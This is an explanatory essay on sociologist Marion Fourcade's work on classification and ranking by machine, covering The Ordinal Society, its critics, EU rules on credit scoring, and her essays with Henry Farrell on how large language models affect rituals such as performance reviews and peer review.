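# Marion Fourcade's Sociology of Ranking in Debates over AI Governance and AI Risk

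## How Fourcade explains classification and ranking by machine

Marion Fourcade is a professor of sociology at the University of California, Berkeley. She studies how institutions sort people into categories and rank them, and what changes when software does the sorting. Her views on artificial intelligence grew out of this older interest in classification. Her 2010 book, *Economists and Societies*, was about the economics profession in the United States, Britain and France. Since then, much of her writing has dealt with credit scores, online platforms and machine learning, which finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Kieran Healy, a sociologist at Duke University, is her main co-author on scoring and ranking. With Henry Farrell, a professor of international affairs at Johns Hopkins University, she has compared machine learning with bureaucracy and markets.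 With Jenna Burrell, she has described a "coding elite", the people who own, control or write the software and data on which institutions depend.

### Three kinds of judgment

In her 2016 article *Ordinalization*, Fourcade distinguished nominal, cardinal and ordinal judgments. A nominal judgment is about kind, such as whether someone is a student or a pensioner. A cardinal judgment is about quantity, such as an income of $40,000. An ordinal judgment is about relative position, such as whether one borrower is safer to lend to than another. She uses "ordinalization" to mean the spread of ordinal judgments across areas of social life.

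In practice, people mix categories and measurements. Fourcade and Healy (2017) argued in *Categories All the Way Down* that institutions keep turning measurements into categories and then building new measurements on those categories, until it is hard to tell where the divisions came from.

Rank does have one peculiarity, though, and an invented example brings it out. Ten people apply to a lender that has five loans to give. Their scores run from 600 to 690 in steps of ten, and the lender picks the top five. Now suppose all ten mend their ways and each gains 20 points. The scores run from 620 to 710, the order is the same as before, and the lender refuses the same five people. If the lender had instead offered a loan to everyone with at least 650 points, the improvement would have raised the number of loans from five to seven. Everybody can gain points, but nobody can climb a ranking unless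 somebody else drops. (Real lenders usually work with cut-offs and interest rates rather than a fixed stock of loans, so an actual credit score behaves partly like a quantity and partly like a rank.)

### The argument of *The Ordinal Society*

Fourcade and Healy set out the full argument in *The Ordinal Society* (2024). They call a society ordinal when automated ranking and matching create the social order, justify it and serve to govern it.

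Machine classification begins with data. Companies offer search, maps and social networks for free, and users let them record what they do. Fourcade and Healy call this a "Maussian bargain", after Marcel Mauss, the anthropologist who described how gifts create obligations. Genicot (2024), in *Classer, évaluer, hiérarchiser*, points out that they also stress how often companies capture data without the person's knowledge. Identifiers such as a loyalty card, an IP address or a phone's serial number then allow a company to join records from many places into one file on one person.

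In *Every Relevant Detail*, the legal scholar Viljoen (2025) picks out two small cases from the book. In 2009 Facebook introduced the "Like" button, which replaced a written "congratulations!" with something the company could count. Users asked for more buttons, and each new reaction gave the company a little more information about them. In 2015 the consortium that manages emojis added skin tones because people wanted to see themselves represented, and the change also gave companies an unobtrusive way to gather data on race and ethnicity. Users brought their social lives to the platforms voluntarily, and the platforms' owners made those lives easier to measure.

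Organisations then turn the files into scores. Banks consult a credit score before they lend, and employers use hiring software. Genicot adds that states use models to estimate whether a migrant might be a terrorist or a benefit claimant might be a fraud. The inputs are mostly traces of behaviour rather than the old demographic categories. In Viljoen's example, an advertising system puts her in a cluster of people who buy cat food, live in Ann Arbor and read e-books, without needing to establish that she is a woman.

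A score matters once an organisation uses it to match people with something. Fourcade and Healy's model case is TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating method for Xbox players. It updates each player's rating after every game, puts the best players on a public leaderboard and matches everyone with opponents of roughly equal skill, so the same rating both ranks players and groups them. In a video game, the designers define success. Fourcade and Healy think that companies are extending the method to dating, taxi rides, jobs and loans, where the stakes are higher and success is much less clearly defined.

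Matching leads to unequal life chances, the term sociologists since Max Weber have used for people's opportunities. People with similar records get similar offers, and Fourcade and Healy call the positions this puts them in "classification situations". A model's results can differ by race or sex even if it uses neither as an input, because past disadvantage has shaped the behaviour that it does use.

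The last step is moral. A score based on so much information about one person's actions looks accurate, and it also looks fair because it seems to judge people as individuals by what they did. Genicot observes that this claim to both objectivity and justice makes such rankings very hard to dispute. A structural obstacle in society comes to look like a bad habit, and the obvious remedy is then for the person to behave better. In any given market, however, "better" behavior tends to mean whatever makes a sale profitable.

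#### Eigencapital, and why people like being ranked

Fourcade and Healy call the advantage of being well placed in such a society "eigencapital". Someone with a lot of it has a digital record that gets them quickly through credit checks, hiring platforms and border controls. The word combines "eigenvector" with Pierre Bourdieu's "cultural capital", the non-monetary assets, such as tastes, manners and credentials, that make life easier for some people. An eigenvector can summarise position in a network. In the simplest version, each member's score is proportional to the sum of the scores of the members connected to it. Google's PageRank works on a related principle, ranking a page highly when highly ranked pages link to it.

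Nobody has calculated a person's total eigencapital, and Fourcade and Healy admit that the data are not held in one place. The concept still helps identify odd transactions. Viljoen notes that dating apps sell subscriptions that let users compensate for a poor position in the matching system by paying, which somewhat undermines the idea that the position was deserved.

People often welcome this, and Fourcade and Healy take the pleasure seriously. The car arrives when the passenger needs it, and the feed shows the right joke. Being assessed on an individual record can also be a real improvement for someone whom institutions used to turn away as a member of the wrong group. Migozzi (2025) adds in *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?* that few borrowers would accept the label "subprime", but plenty of people work and pay to become "premium" members of something, and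 hand over their data in the process.

Fourcade and Healy (2025) restated the argument in *Authenticate Thyself*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, with more emphasis on authentication. Digital systems confirm who a person is as they act, then store and score the action and immediately use the result to change some outcome. In the passage that Healy (2025) posted when the essay was published, they call the resulting order a sort of paradox, because it appears to free people from the constraints of their social groups by classifying and ranking them more precisely than anyone could before. They describe a self caught between "the push for personal autonomy and the pull of platform dependency".

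### High modernism and high-tech modernism

Ranking is far older than computing. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) explain what machine learning changed by drawing a comparison with James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott used "high modernism" for the remaking of society by states and experts through broad, standard categories. Officials imposed surnames so they could tax individuals, and planners redesigned the streets of Paris so they could control the city. Farrell and Fourcade's "high-tech modernism" is the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life.

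Officials and professionals did most of the classifying under high modernism, though businesses did some too. Grain buyers, for example, drew up grades that favoured them over farmers. Under high-tech modernism, platform companies have taken over much of this work. They choose what their software should maximise, such as the time users spend on a site, and the staff who make these choices are out of sight.

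The categories are also much finer. "Married", "Irish" and "Christian" are crude, but everyone understands them. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and each choice of film shifts the viewer's place among them and might in principle create a new category. Many such groupings have no name an outsider would recognise.

This affects whether people can object. People who know how an official has classified them can adapt to the category, dispute its boundaries or refuse it, and officials may redraw it in response. The philosopher Ian Hacking called such classifications "interactive". Farrell and Fourcade acknowledge that under the older arrangement, authoritarian governments met resistance with brutality and democratic ones often ignored complaints, especially from marginalised groups. But the public could at least see the categories it was complaining about.

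With machine learning, the feedback loop tends to close, meaning that a system classifies people, records their reactions and reclassifies them without their knowing. In a hypothetical case, a video site classifies a viewer as a fan of courtroom dramas, recommends one, records that the viewer stopped watching after ten minutes and moves the viewer to another group. The viewer's reaction quickly changes the classification, but only as data, and the viewer never has a chance to object to the category itself.

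Some of the rankings Fourcade studies are public, such as Xbox leaderboards and follower counts, and people watch these numbers obsessively and try to raise them. These visible scores work differently from the hidden loop and have different politics. Fourcade's essay with Farrell is mostly about the hidden loop, while her book with Healy covers both.

### From redlining to the phone battery

Farrell and Fourcade use the history of credit in the United States to show the change. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged borrowers by race or sex, or by stand-ins such as marital status. They also redlined poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods, marking them off as bad places to lend. Techniques for scoring the riskiness of individual borrowers flourished only after the law forbade discrimination by category.

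This was a gain in fairness, and Fourcade does not deny it. A lender that goes by repayment history can approve a reliable borrower in a neighbourhood where lenders used to refuse everyone. But Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, recalls that Fourcade and Healy described in 2013 how scoring let more people borrow but lenders then charged them according to risk, so that groups they had once excluded now paid more.

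Contesting a decision became harder at the same time. The prejudice in a redlined map was plain to anyone who looked, and the people living inside the line shared an obvious grievance. A credit score gives each borrower a separate number based on their own history. Machine learning takes this further by using much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of the applicant's phone, which is Farrell and Fourcade's example. A borrower can do something about missed payments, but it is hard to find out that battery level counted or to know what to do about it.

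The battery example is limited evidence of how American lenders behave. Farrell and Fourcade take it from Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018), a book about China and Silicon Valley, and give no figure for how many American lenders do anything similar. They also say that racial disparity survives in behavioural scores and is harder to see, but they don't measure how much survives. The history does support the claim that a lender can become fairer, by no longer using race at all, while its customers become less able to challenge its decisions. The European Union's safeguards for "high-risk" systems try to address this problem.

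### Critics and replies

Reviewers have mostly admired *The Ordinal Society*, but many of their objections concern how widely its claims apply. Chorev, a sociologist at Brown University, doubts that anyone wants the single ranking that eigencapital seems to imply. A credit card company and a university admissions office need to know different things, so she sees no reason for them to share a metric. She also sees little evidence of a move toward a single ranking outside China. Fourcade and Healy answer that they never predicted one score for everybody. China has several social credit systems, the United States has many competing credit scores, and a single credit score represents eigencapital about as well as a single diploma represents cultural capital.

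That answer seems fair, though it makes eigencapital a looser idea than its mathematical name suggests. If each institution reads a person's data in its own way, the same person may have a lot of eigencapital at the bank and little at the border. Chorev would rather ask how one kind of advantage converts into another, as when an influencer turns popularity into income. The two sides are close on this point. Fourcade and Healy reply that eigencapital consists of numbers from the start, so it converts into money more readily than taste or education does.

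Chorev also finds the book unclear on whether ranking by machine creates new inequalities or reproduces old ones. Fourcade and Healy don't address this directly in their reply. The history of credit suggests that ranking can do both, but it would help to know how much it does of each.

Greta Krippner, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, finds the argument somewhat "totalizing" and offers insurance as a counterexample. Insurers advertise prices that follow a customer's own driving or daily steps, yet, as Krippner shows, they still set most prices by group, using sex, age and marital status. She would rather treat ordinalization as one of several processes within a wider "unbundling" of goods, identities and institutions into smaller pieces. Fourcade and Healy reply that the law lets insurers keep their old categories, which weakens the incentive to change, and that the industry is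 moving toward individual pricing anyway. They also argue that a set of groups with different prices is not fundamentally different from a set of individual scores. Schools, for example, create a category of "gifted" children by setting a cutoff on an IQ scale. They develop this point at length in *The Duality of Categories and Attributes*, part of an exchange with Krippner and her co-author Dan Hirschman.

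The first reply involves conceding that legal rules help decide how far ranking spreads. The second affects how we read the credit story. If categories and scores are two forms of the same thing, then redlining must have been easier to fight because people could see it and knew who else it affected, not merely because it used a category. People might then also be able to challenge a score collectively if lenders had to publish and explain it.

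Other reviewers think the concept covers too many things. Genicot objects that a customer's rating of a taxi driver expresses an opinion and measures reputation, whereas a credit score is a statistical prediction, and that Parcoursup, the French system that assigns students to universities, is a matching procedure with its own aims and methods. Viljoen makes a similar point about profit. Tesla can use driving data to set one driver's insurance premium, which ranks that driver. It can also pool the data from all its cars to train automated driving, and the value of that has little to do with anyone's rank. This limits the theory, since much of the value of data for machine learning comes from pooling it.

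Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, asks where the ordinal society exists. Pardo-Guerra points out that Mexico and Brazil have high smartphone use (about 61 and 66 per cent) and use Facebook more per head than the United States does, but finds no direct equivalent there of Credit Karma, a service for tracking and managing one's own credit. Exposure may also vary within a country, for example between a porter at a Cambridge college and a young service worker in Manchester. Fourcade and Healy largely agree. They add that poor people, who rely more on public benefits, face more intrusive state surveillance, while ranking takes a different form for the privileged. In spring 2025, for example, eight leading American colleges announced that they would consider applicants' civility in peer-scored online debates. Pardo-Guerra also asks whether any of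 this was inevitable. Fourcade and Healy say it was not, and that the decisive turn came when web companies made advertising their main source of revenue.

Migozzi also calls the book Western-centric, but his own research is some of the better evidence that its ideas apply outside the West. He began fieldwork in South Africa in 2015 planning to study house prices and segregation, but township estate agents and bankers kept bringing up credit scores. Bad scores shut people out of mortgages in a country where home ownership was supposed to help repair the damage of apartheid. He also complains that Fourcade and Healy never define "digital capitalism" and that they leave out cities, where most of the data and the customers are. He asks whether the American version of the ordinal society is a breeding ground for fascism. The parallels he draws between the book's account of online politics and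 a historian's definition of fascism give him reason to ask, but they don't settle the question.

Viljoen's main difficulty is with the way Fourcade and Healy end, by suggesting that life in the ordinal society "may well be unbearable". She cannot tell exactly whether the trouble is that machines rationalise so much of life or that the outcomes are so unequal. Unequal outcomes are not always thought unjust, since few would call it an injustice that some people are more sought after than others on dating apps. A lawyer needs to know which problem is meant, because a remedy for unequal loans would not restore lost spontaneity, or vice versa.

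The book is gloomiest about collective action. Fourcade and Healy think that fine-grained ranking separates people who might otherwise have acted together. Chorev offers Black Lives Matter and the Palestinian solidarity movement as counterexamples, since both drew in many people from outside the group most affected. Farrell, who admires the book, wonders whether there is more room for change than its closing pages allow. He suggests that enthusiasms spread quickly among people who cannot understand the systems around them, and that this counteracts the tendency to split people into individuals, though not necessarily with good results.

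Fourcade and Healy responded to four reviews in January 2026. According to the abstract in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, they accept that traditional forms of resistance are much needed but maintain that people find them difficult to mobilise against ordinal systems. Chorev's examples do not quite refute this. Black Lives Matter formed around race, a category that everybody can see, and the solidarity movement formed around a war. The disagreement is about people whose only common bond is a low score, and neither movement began among such people.

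## What she says about regulating data-driven systems

Fourcade does not propose a regulatory programme. In April 2024 she told Berkeley News, her university's news site, that *The Ordinal Society* offers no solutions. She also said that the European Union's safeguards do not reverse the conversion of social relations into algorithms. She thought universal programmes deserve new thought, because a good open to everyone does not require sorting people. Most rules for data-driven systems leave the systems in place and are meant to correct them through bias audits, explanations or human review. Her remark about universal programmes raises the prior question of whether to sort people at all.

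Fourcade is silent on remedies partly for reasons of method. One reviewer, Michelle Jackson, suggested that critics of such a society can either reform it or revolt. In *Tales of light and darkness*, Fourcade and Healy (2025) concede that their book is "stubbornly mute about prescriptions", explaining that they set policy aside to study how scoring makes inequality look deserved. They add that people often fight particular systems, but it is hard to outlaw something like Uber when drivers and passengers both want it. Fourcade had said more about remedies a few years earlier, in two articles on citizenship and one on government, which contain most of the reasoning behind the interview remark.

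### The case for not sorting

Fourcade (2021) argues in *Ordinal citizenship* that scoring systems, especially private ones, exist to extract value and reward merit only when the two coincide. Credit card companies, for example, favour customers with long credit histories and heavy, varied borrowing over prudent people who seldom borrow. A person can also drop down a scale just because the company has changed its rules.

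A fairer scoring system would still rank people. Even if auditors removed all racial bias from a lender's model, the applicants ranked lowest would still pay more for loans or go without. Fourcade adds that any ranking of people turns into a moral order, in which those at the bottom come to think they belong there.

Some goods, however, can be distributed without ranking people. Fourcade draws on T. H. Marshall, the British sociologist who described social rights as the twentieth century's addition to civil and political rights. Social rights gave citizens a claim to schooling, healthcare, housing and social insurance, whatever their wealth. Fourcade grants that governments delivered these rights incompletely and often brutally. But in *The unbearable rightness of being ranked*, a reply to commentators, Fourcade (2021) argues that wherever social rights exist, they have brought relief to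 people shut out of the labour market or unable to get essentials such as healthcare. She has a "faint hope" that universal policies and public goods will become attractive again, partly because they are much easier to administer.

A hypothetical school lunch program illustrates the administrative point. A city that feeds only poor children has to collect family incomes, set a cut-off, look for cheats and hear appeals, while a city that feeds every child only has to count them. The second city spends more on food, some of it for families who could have paid, but it has no model to audit and excludes no family for earning slightly too much.

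If all this is right, deciding whether to sort comes before deciding how to sort fairly. Audits still matter once somebody has decided that sorting is necessary, and Fourcade does not say they are useless.

Ranking people is often necessary. There are fewer donor kidneys than patients who need them, and no country offers a visa to everyone who wants one. A waiting list does not avoid ranking by Fourcade's account, since she counts queues among the moral orders. A lottery might, but few people would want kidneys allocated that way. Ranking can also improve on what came before. Fourcade mentions in a note that Canada introduced its points system for immigrants as part of an official effort to end racial discrimination. She has no general method for allocating scarce goods, and the argument for universal programmes does not supply one.

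Education, as she describes it, is a harder case for her argument. Governments opened schools to everybody, but ranking soon reappeared there as grades and degrees, and the children of the well-off got most of the best ones. Fourcade sees this as a general tendency for people to look for new ways to differ whenever a society makes them equal in one respect. When a good is open to all, no one has to decide who qualifies for it. The argument therefore works better for school lunches than for schools, where people may well rank each other after everyone has been admitted.

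It also works better for services than for cash. She reports that lending grew rapidly in Latin America, South Africa and India after governments introduced basic income support, because lenders could count on the state payments. A universal grant could therefore lead to its recipients being credit scored again. Her evidence supports providing free clinics rather than giving people money to pay for them, though she does not draw this conclusion herself.

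### When the government does the scoring

Public provision is a way out of ranking only if the state doesn't rank people too. In *Learning Like a State* (2020), Fourcade and the legal scholar Jeffrey Gordon argue that it increasingly does. They call a government a "dataist state" if it treats society as streams of data and judges its success by how well events match its predictions. The planners James Scott described forced people into broad categories, whereas this state collects whatever data it can and lets the categories emerge.

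But the problems officials notice then depend on which data are available. Italian tax authorities experimented with comparing people's recorded spending with the income they declared. This may catch a shopkeeper who hides cash income, but not a billionaire with an offshore trust who never spends more than he declares. American systems that were supposed to predict people's health needs turned out to measure health costs, and systems for predicting crime measured police activity. Fourcade and Gordon also think such data push governments to manage individual behaviour instead of addressing causes such as entrenched disadvantage, which nudges cannot remove.

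Scholars have proposed AI oversight boards within agencies and routine comparisons of AI-assisted decisions with human ones, and the law professor Aziz Huq has proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Fourcade and Gordon call these legal reforms a good start. But a government can use the data it holds to justify a decision without justifying why it collected the data. Auditors of a benefit-fraud model, for instance, might establish that it flags the right people but never ask why the agency wanted claimants' records.

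For that second kind of accountability, Fourcade and Gordon turn to Frank Pasquale, another legal scholar, who distinguishes two waves of effort to hold algorithms to account. Reformers in the first wave wanted people to be able to inspect systems, opt out of them and be safe from biased ones, while those in the second want citizens to be able to challenge a ranking system's very existence. One of Fourcade and Gordon's examples of citizens preserving a value they care about is San Francisco's ordinance banning facial recognition. They also imagine groups of internet users deliberating over tracking systems and accepting or rejecting them for their social effects. In a shorter version for the Law and Political Economy Project's blog, they describe a programme they call "digital socialism", which would turn basic digital infrastructure into public utilities where feasible and possibly take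 search and social media out of the market. Some platforms might become cooperatives, and others might close. These are by far the most concrete remedies Fourcade has put her name to, though she proposed them jointly with Gordon and they borrow heavily from other people's proposals.

Fourcade and Gordon do not want to go back to the official with a rubber stamp. They write that this official was sometimes corrupt, often prejudiced and frequently incompetent, and that well-calibrated software may reduce bias. They also describe a case from Idaho, where a new budget tool sharply cut the Medicaid benefits of a group of disabled people. It took four years and a class action with four thousand plaintiffs to find the cause, which was a series of gross mistakes in a spreadsheet. No artificial intelligence was involved, and Fourcade and Gordon conclude that the mere idea of an algorithm gave officials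 political cover. But the lawsuit did eventually uncover the error, which is some evidence for the value of explanation and review.

India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, is a more awkward example. Fourcade and Gordon describe how it became a civil liberties nightmare as its mandates grew and private interests moved in. Chorev points out that it also let previously undocumented people receive welfare benefits. Universal programmes reduce the need for data but don't remove it, because a government still has to identify people to give them a benefit.

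### What European law gives a refused borrower

Fourcade's remark about European safeguards is easiest to test in the case of someone who has been refused a loan. Several EU rules might help that person in different ways.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans social scoring, and the ban has applied since February 2025 to companies as well as governments. It covers systems that judge people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A borrower might have a complaint if a lender marked them down for conduct in an unrelated part of life. The lender who looks at phone batteries would at least have to justify doing so. Ordinary credit scoring based on relevant financial information remains lawful.

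The same Act classes credit scoring as "high-risk". Developers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A person refused credit can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Anyone refused a loan in 2026 can therefore rely more on data protection law than on the Act.

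That law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An agency in that position must qualify for one of the law's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. The borrower can then usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

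This closed a gap, since otherwise the bank and the agency could each have blamed the other. But the agency may continue scoring, and a bank can stay outside the ruling if its staff make a genuine decision with the score as one of several factors. It is unclear how genuine such decisions are, though. Fourcade and Gordon, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's research on American social services, describe a caseworker who starts to doubt her own assessment when the computer's differs.

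In the second ruling, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the material is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

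A refused borrower can use such an explanation to find a mistake or to learn what to change. Fourcade's criticism applies to the second use, because telling people which behaviour would have raised their score coaches them while the company still chooses what to reward. Each borrower also gets the explanation separately, so it does little to reveal a grievance that many share.

She is right about credit, since these rules make scoring more accurate and easier to contest but don't stop lenders from scoring. Her remark is too sweeping for European law in general, because the AI Act bans some kinds of sorting. It prohibits social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, the use of AI to read workers' and pupils' emotions. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also bars lenders from using social networks as a source when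 they assess whether someone can afford a loan. This partly addresses the question of which data anyone should collect, which Fourcade and Gordon wanted governments to face.

Lending cannot be universal, because a bank that lent to everyone who asked would have to charge reliable borrowers for the defaults of the rest, or fail. Fourcade could best reply by asking what people are borrowing for. She notes that by February 2020, 45 American states had put personal finance in their school curriculum standards, and that advocates present good credit as protection against the emergencies that Marshall thought called for public solidarity. If hospital treatment is free, nobody needs a good credit score to pay for it. People would still need mortgages, and for those the audits and explanations are worth having.

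### What legal scholars take from the book

In a March 2026 review of *The Ordinal Society* for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, Hannah Bloch-Wehba draws on the book to argue that discrimination law fits individual scoring badly, to the extent that the law responds to the harm of being lumped together with others. American equal protection doctrine bars intentional discrimination and racial classification, and due process protects a person's interest in an accurate decision and a chance to appeal. A lender that assesses each applicant on hundreds of data points seems to be doing what the law requires, even though the results reproduce the old inequalities. Bloch-Wehba also expects less than many lawyers do from rules aimed at one company, such as Google, or one harm, such as bias in hiring, because institutions generally have changed how they measure people. She agrees that the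 book supplies no concrete legal tools.

The sociologist Chorev thinks that Fourcade and Healy gave regulation too small a role in their account. She argues that the step from sharing data to being ranked would have looked less inevitable if they had compared jurisdictions. They reply in the same symposium that governments have had limited success in curbing technology companies through regulation or antitrust enforcement. They add that public provision of services such as search seems inconceivable to American policymakers, although public money helped build the infrastructure beneath them. Their reply describes the United States fairly, but it does not really answer Chorev's point, because the European rules show that the terms on which companies collect and use data vary with the law.

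In *Every Relevant Detail*, Salomé Viljoen worries that if critics treat agencies and companies as two versions of the same measuring system, readers may conclude that governments should attempt less. She finds it odd to compare today's platforms with Scott's planners, because the planners had a public aim, however badly they pursued it, whereas the ordinal society grew unplanned out of companies' search for profit and users' curiosity and vanity. Viljoen thinks the administrative state is perhaps the only institution large enough to counter digital companies. Universal programmes also depend on it to raise taxes and run clinics.

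## What she says about the social effects of large language models

Fourcade's work on credit and welfare is about machines that classify people. A large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language, can also write people's judgments of one another. Fourcade and Henry Farrell (2024) discuss what this does to organisations in *Large language models will upend human rituals*, an essay published in *The Economist* in September 2024. They look at judgments that a manager or a professor is still supposed to make, whereas their earlier essay was about high-tech modernism, which leaves the sorting to software.

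They use "ritual" broadly, for the performances that everyday life depends on, such as being polite, dressing appropriately and following procedure. Organisations have many, including reference letters, annual appraisals and mandatory statements. People may roll their eyes at these, but each performance confirms that there are rules and that colleagues expect one another to follow them. It also leaves a record that helps the organisation keep track of things.

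Much of this language is dull on purpose. Fourcade and Farrell write that when the Republican National Committee asked job applicants whether the 2020 election was stolen, it wanted a show of loyalty to Donald Trump, not their opinions. An LLM suits such prompts because it can produce the required clichés with slight variations. They think a machine's words may serve as well as a person's, or better, for a shibboleth like this.

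They worry more about rituals that are also supposed to produce knowledge, such as peer review, in which researchers assess a colleague's paper before a journal publishes it. Fourcade and Farrell admit that reviewers are often irrational, jealous or sloppy, but they consider the institution essential to scientific progress. They conclude that LLMs can "divorce ceremony from thoughtfulness, and judgment from knowledge". They call this danger "decoupling", meaning that the ceremony continues but no longer produces real knowledge.

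Farrell went further in a newsletter post that Fourcade did not co-write. *There's a killer app for Large Language Models* uses the idea of common knowledge to explain why LLMs are so good at ritual. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The game theorist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies create common knowledge because everyone in the audience can see that the others have heard the same message. Thomas Schelling, also a game theorist, asked his students how they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. They tended to pick Grand Central Station at midday, which was obvious to them and which they could expect others to find obvious too. Farrell noticed that ChatGPT is very good at finding such answers.

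He also tells of a friend whose employer required a diversity statement. The friend spent hours writing a thoughtful one, then had ChatGPT write another for comparison. The friend submitted their own but suspected the employer would have preferred ChatGPT's.

### A performance review

Fourcade and Farrell's main example is the annual performance evaluation, which can get an employee promoted or fired. A manager pastes some data into ChatGPT, edits the result a little and saves an hour. They cite the sociologist Erving Goffman's argument that social life depends on people believing in each other's sincerity and performing that belief. A bad evaluation means something different coming from a manager who worked hard on it than from one who may have had ChatGPT write it.

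Suppose an employee reads in her performance review that she "needs to communicate more clearly". In the past she knew that a review took her manager about an hour, and the manager knew that she knew. She might have thought the criticism unfair, but she could treat it as somebody's opinion of her work, ask for examples and argue. Now the phrasing sounds to her like a chatbot's. The criticism may still be correct, but she can't tell whether her manager believes it, or whether anybody thought about her work at all. If she asks for examples, the manager may go back to the chatbot for some. She signs the form anyway, and if the manager guesses why, they both know that they are treating the review as a formality.

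The employee's suspicion does some of this damage even if it is wrong. Imagine a firm with ten careful managers and ten careless ones. All the careful managers write detailed reviews, and so does one of the careless ones. Ten of the eleven detailed reviews come from careful managers, so detail is good evidence of care. Once the careless managers have a chatbot, all twenty write detailed reviews, and an employee can no longer use detail to judge whether her manager was careful. The careful managers have lost their way of showing that they took trouble, even though they write their reviews as they did before.

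### Effort as proof

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) worked out the general theory behind this example in *Undermining Mental Proof*, which Farrell recommends in his post as a similar argument. They define a mental proof as an observable action people use to certify an unobservable fact about their own minds, and describe two ways it can work.

The first is costly signalling, an idea from economics and biology. A careful apology might take an evening to write. Only someone who values the friendship will spend that evening, so the apology is evidence to the injured friend that the writer cares. If a machine can write it in thirty seconds, someone who doesn't value the friendship will send one too, and the friend learns nothing from receiving it.

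The second comes from cryptography, where a person can prove that they know something by doing what would be almost impossible without that knowledge. The proof must always let an honest prover convince the other side, and almost never let a dishonest one do so. A good apology works partly in this way, because it is hard to describe how an action hurt somebody without understanding the hurt. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think an apology has to pass both tests, so it fails if it is heartfelt but misunderstands the offence, or if it is accurate but looks dashed off.

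Their theory makes the performance review a weaker case than it first appears. Mental proofs matter most when people have no other grounds for trust, and an employee who has worked under the same manager for five years has plenty of other evidence about whether that manager pays attention. She can also question her manager face to face. Cryptographers have found that knowledge is easier to prove when the other side can ask questions, and a manager who never thought about the employee's work would probably struggle in a long conversation about it.

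The theory has more worrying implications for outsiders. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a student in a developing country that lacks a working system of credentials. A thoughtful email to a busy professional used to create opportunities for this student. Once anyone can produce such an email with a short prompt, the student loses that way of getting them, while a student with institutional backing has others. Fourcade studies similar inequalities elsewhere, but her essay with Farrell doesn't discuss this one.

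Wojtowicz and DeDeo also concede that signals can waste effort and put some people at a disadvantage, so everyone may be better off if AI destroys some of them, perhaps including the diversity statement. Where the proof a signal provides is worth keeping, they want people to be able to tell clearly whether somebody used AI to write a message.

### Can a model recognise good work?

Farrell is pessimistic about peer review for two reasons. He thinks LLMs are likely to do terribly at identifying genuinely innovative work, and he thinks review systems depend on legitimacy, meaning that people accept the verdict because they assume the assessor took care over it. The essay doesn't explicitly make the first claim or use the word "legitimacy", although its passage on sincerity comes close to the second claim. Better models could make the first claim false without affecting the second.

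Farrell's post contrasts the first with a more optimistic passage by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work. According to Mollick, 82.4 per cent of scientists found AI peer reviews more useful than at least some of the human reviews they had received. The figure comes from *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in which 308 researchers in AI and computational biology submitted their own papers to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The 82.4 per cent includes everyone except the 17.5 per cent who thought GPT-4's feedback was worse than human feedback. About half of the 82.4 per cent chose the option "less helpful than many" human reviews but more helpful than some. Only 20.4 per cent of all participants rated it above human feedback. The participants had also volunteered, so they were probably more interested in LLMs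 than most scientists.

The same researchers compared GPT-4's comments on 4,805 papers with those of the papers' human reviewers. At *Nature* journals, about 31 per cent of GPT-4's points matched those of any one reviewer, compared with 29 per cent between two human reviewers. But at a leading machine learning conference, GPT-4 was 10.69 times less likely than humans to comment on a paper's novelty. That fits Farrell's suspicion, though a model that seldom mentions novelty may still be able to judge it when asked.

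GPT-4 is now several generations old. A recent paper, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that were at least two points apart and that the researchers had judged with strong confidence. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time, or on about 71 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with 46 for guessing.

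Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also provides little evidence about brilliant ideas, because every proposal came from the same model.

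Estimated agreement among the researchers rose from 53 to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues used scores given after discussion and with strong confidence. Some of the earlier disagreements had arisen because one person had misread a proposal. The confidence filter accounts for part of the rise. Still, the discussions look like an evaluation ceremony that improved the judgment, which is what Fourcade and Farrell fear organisations will lose.

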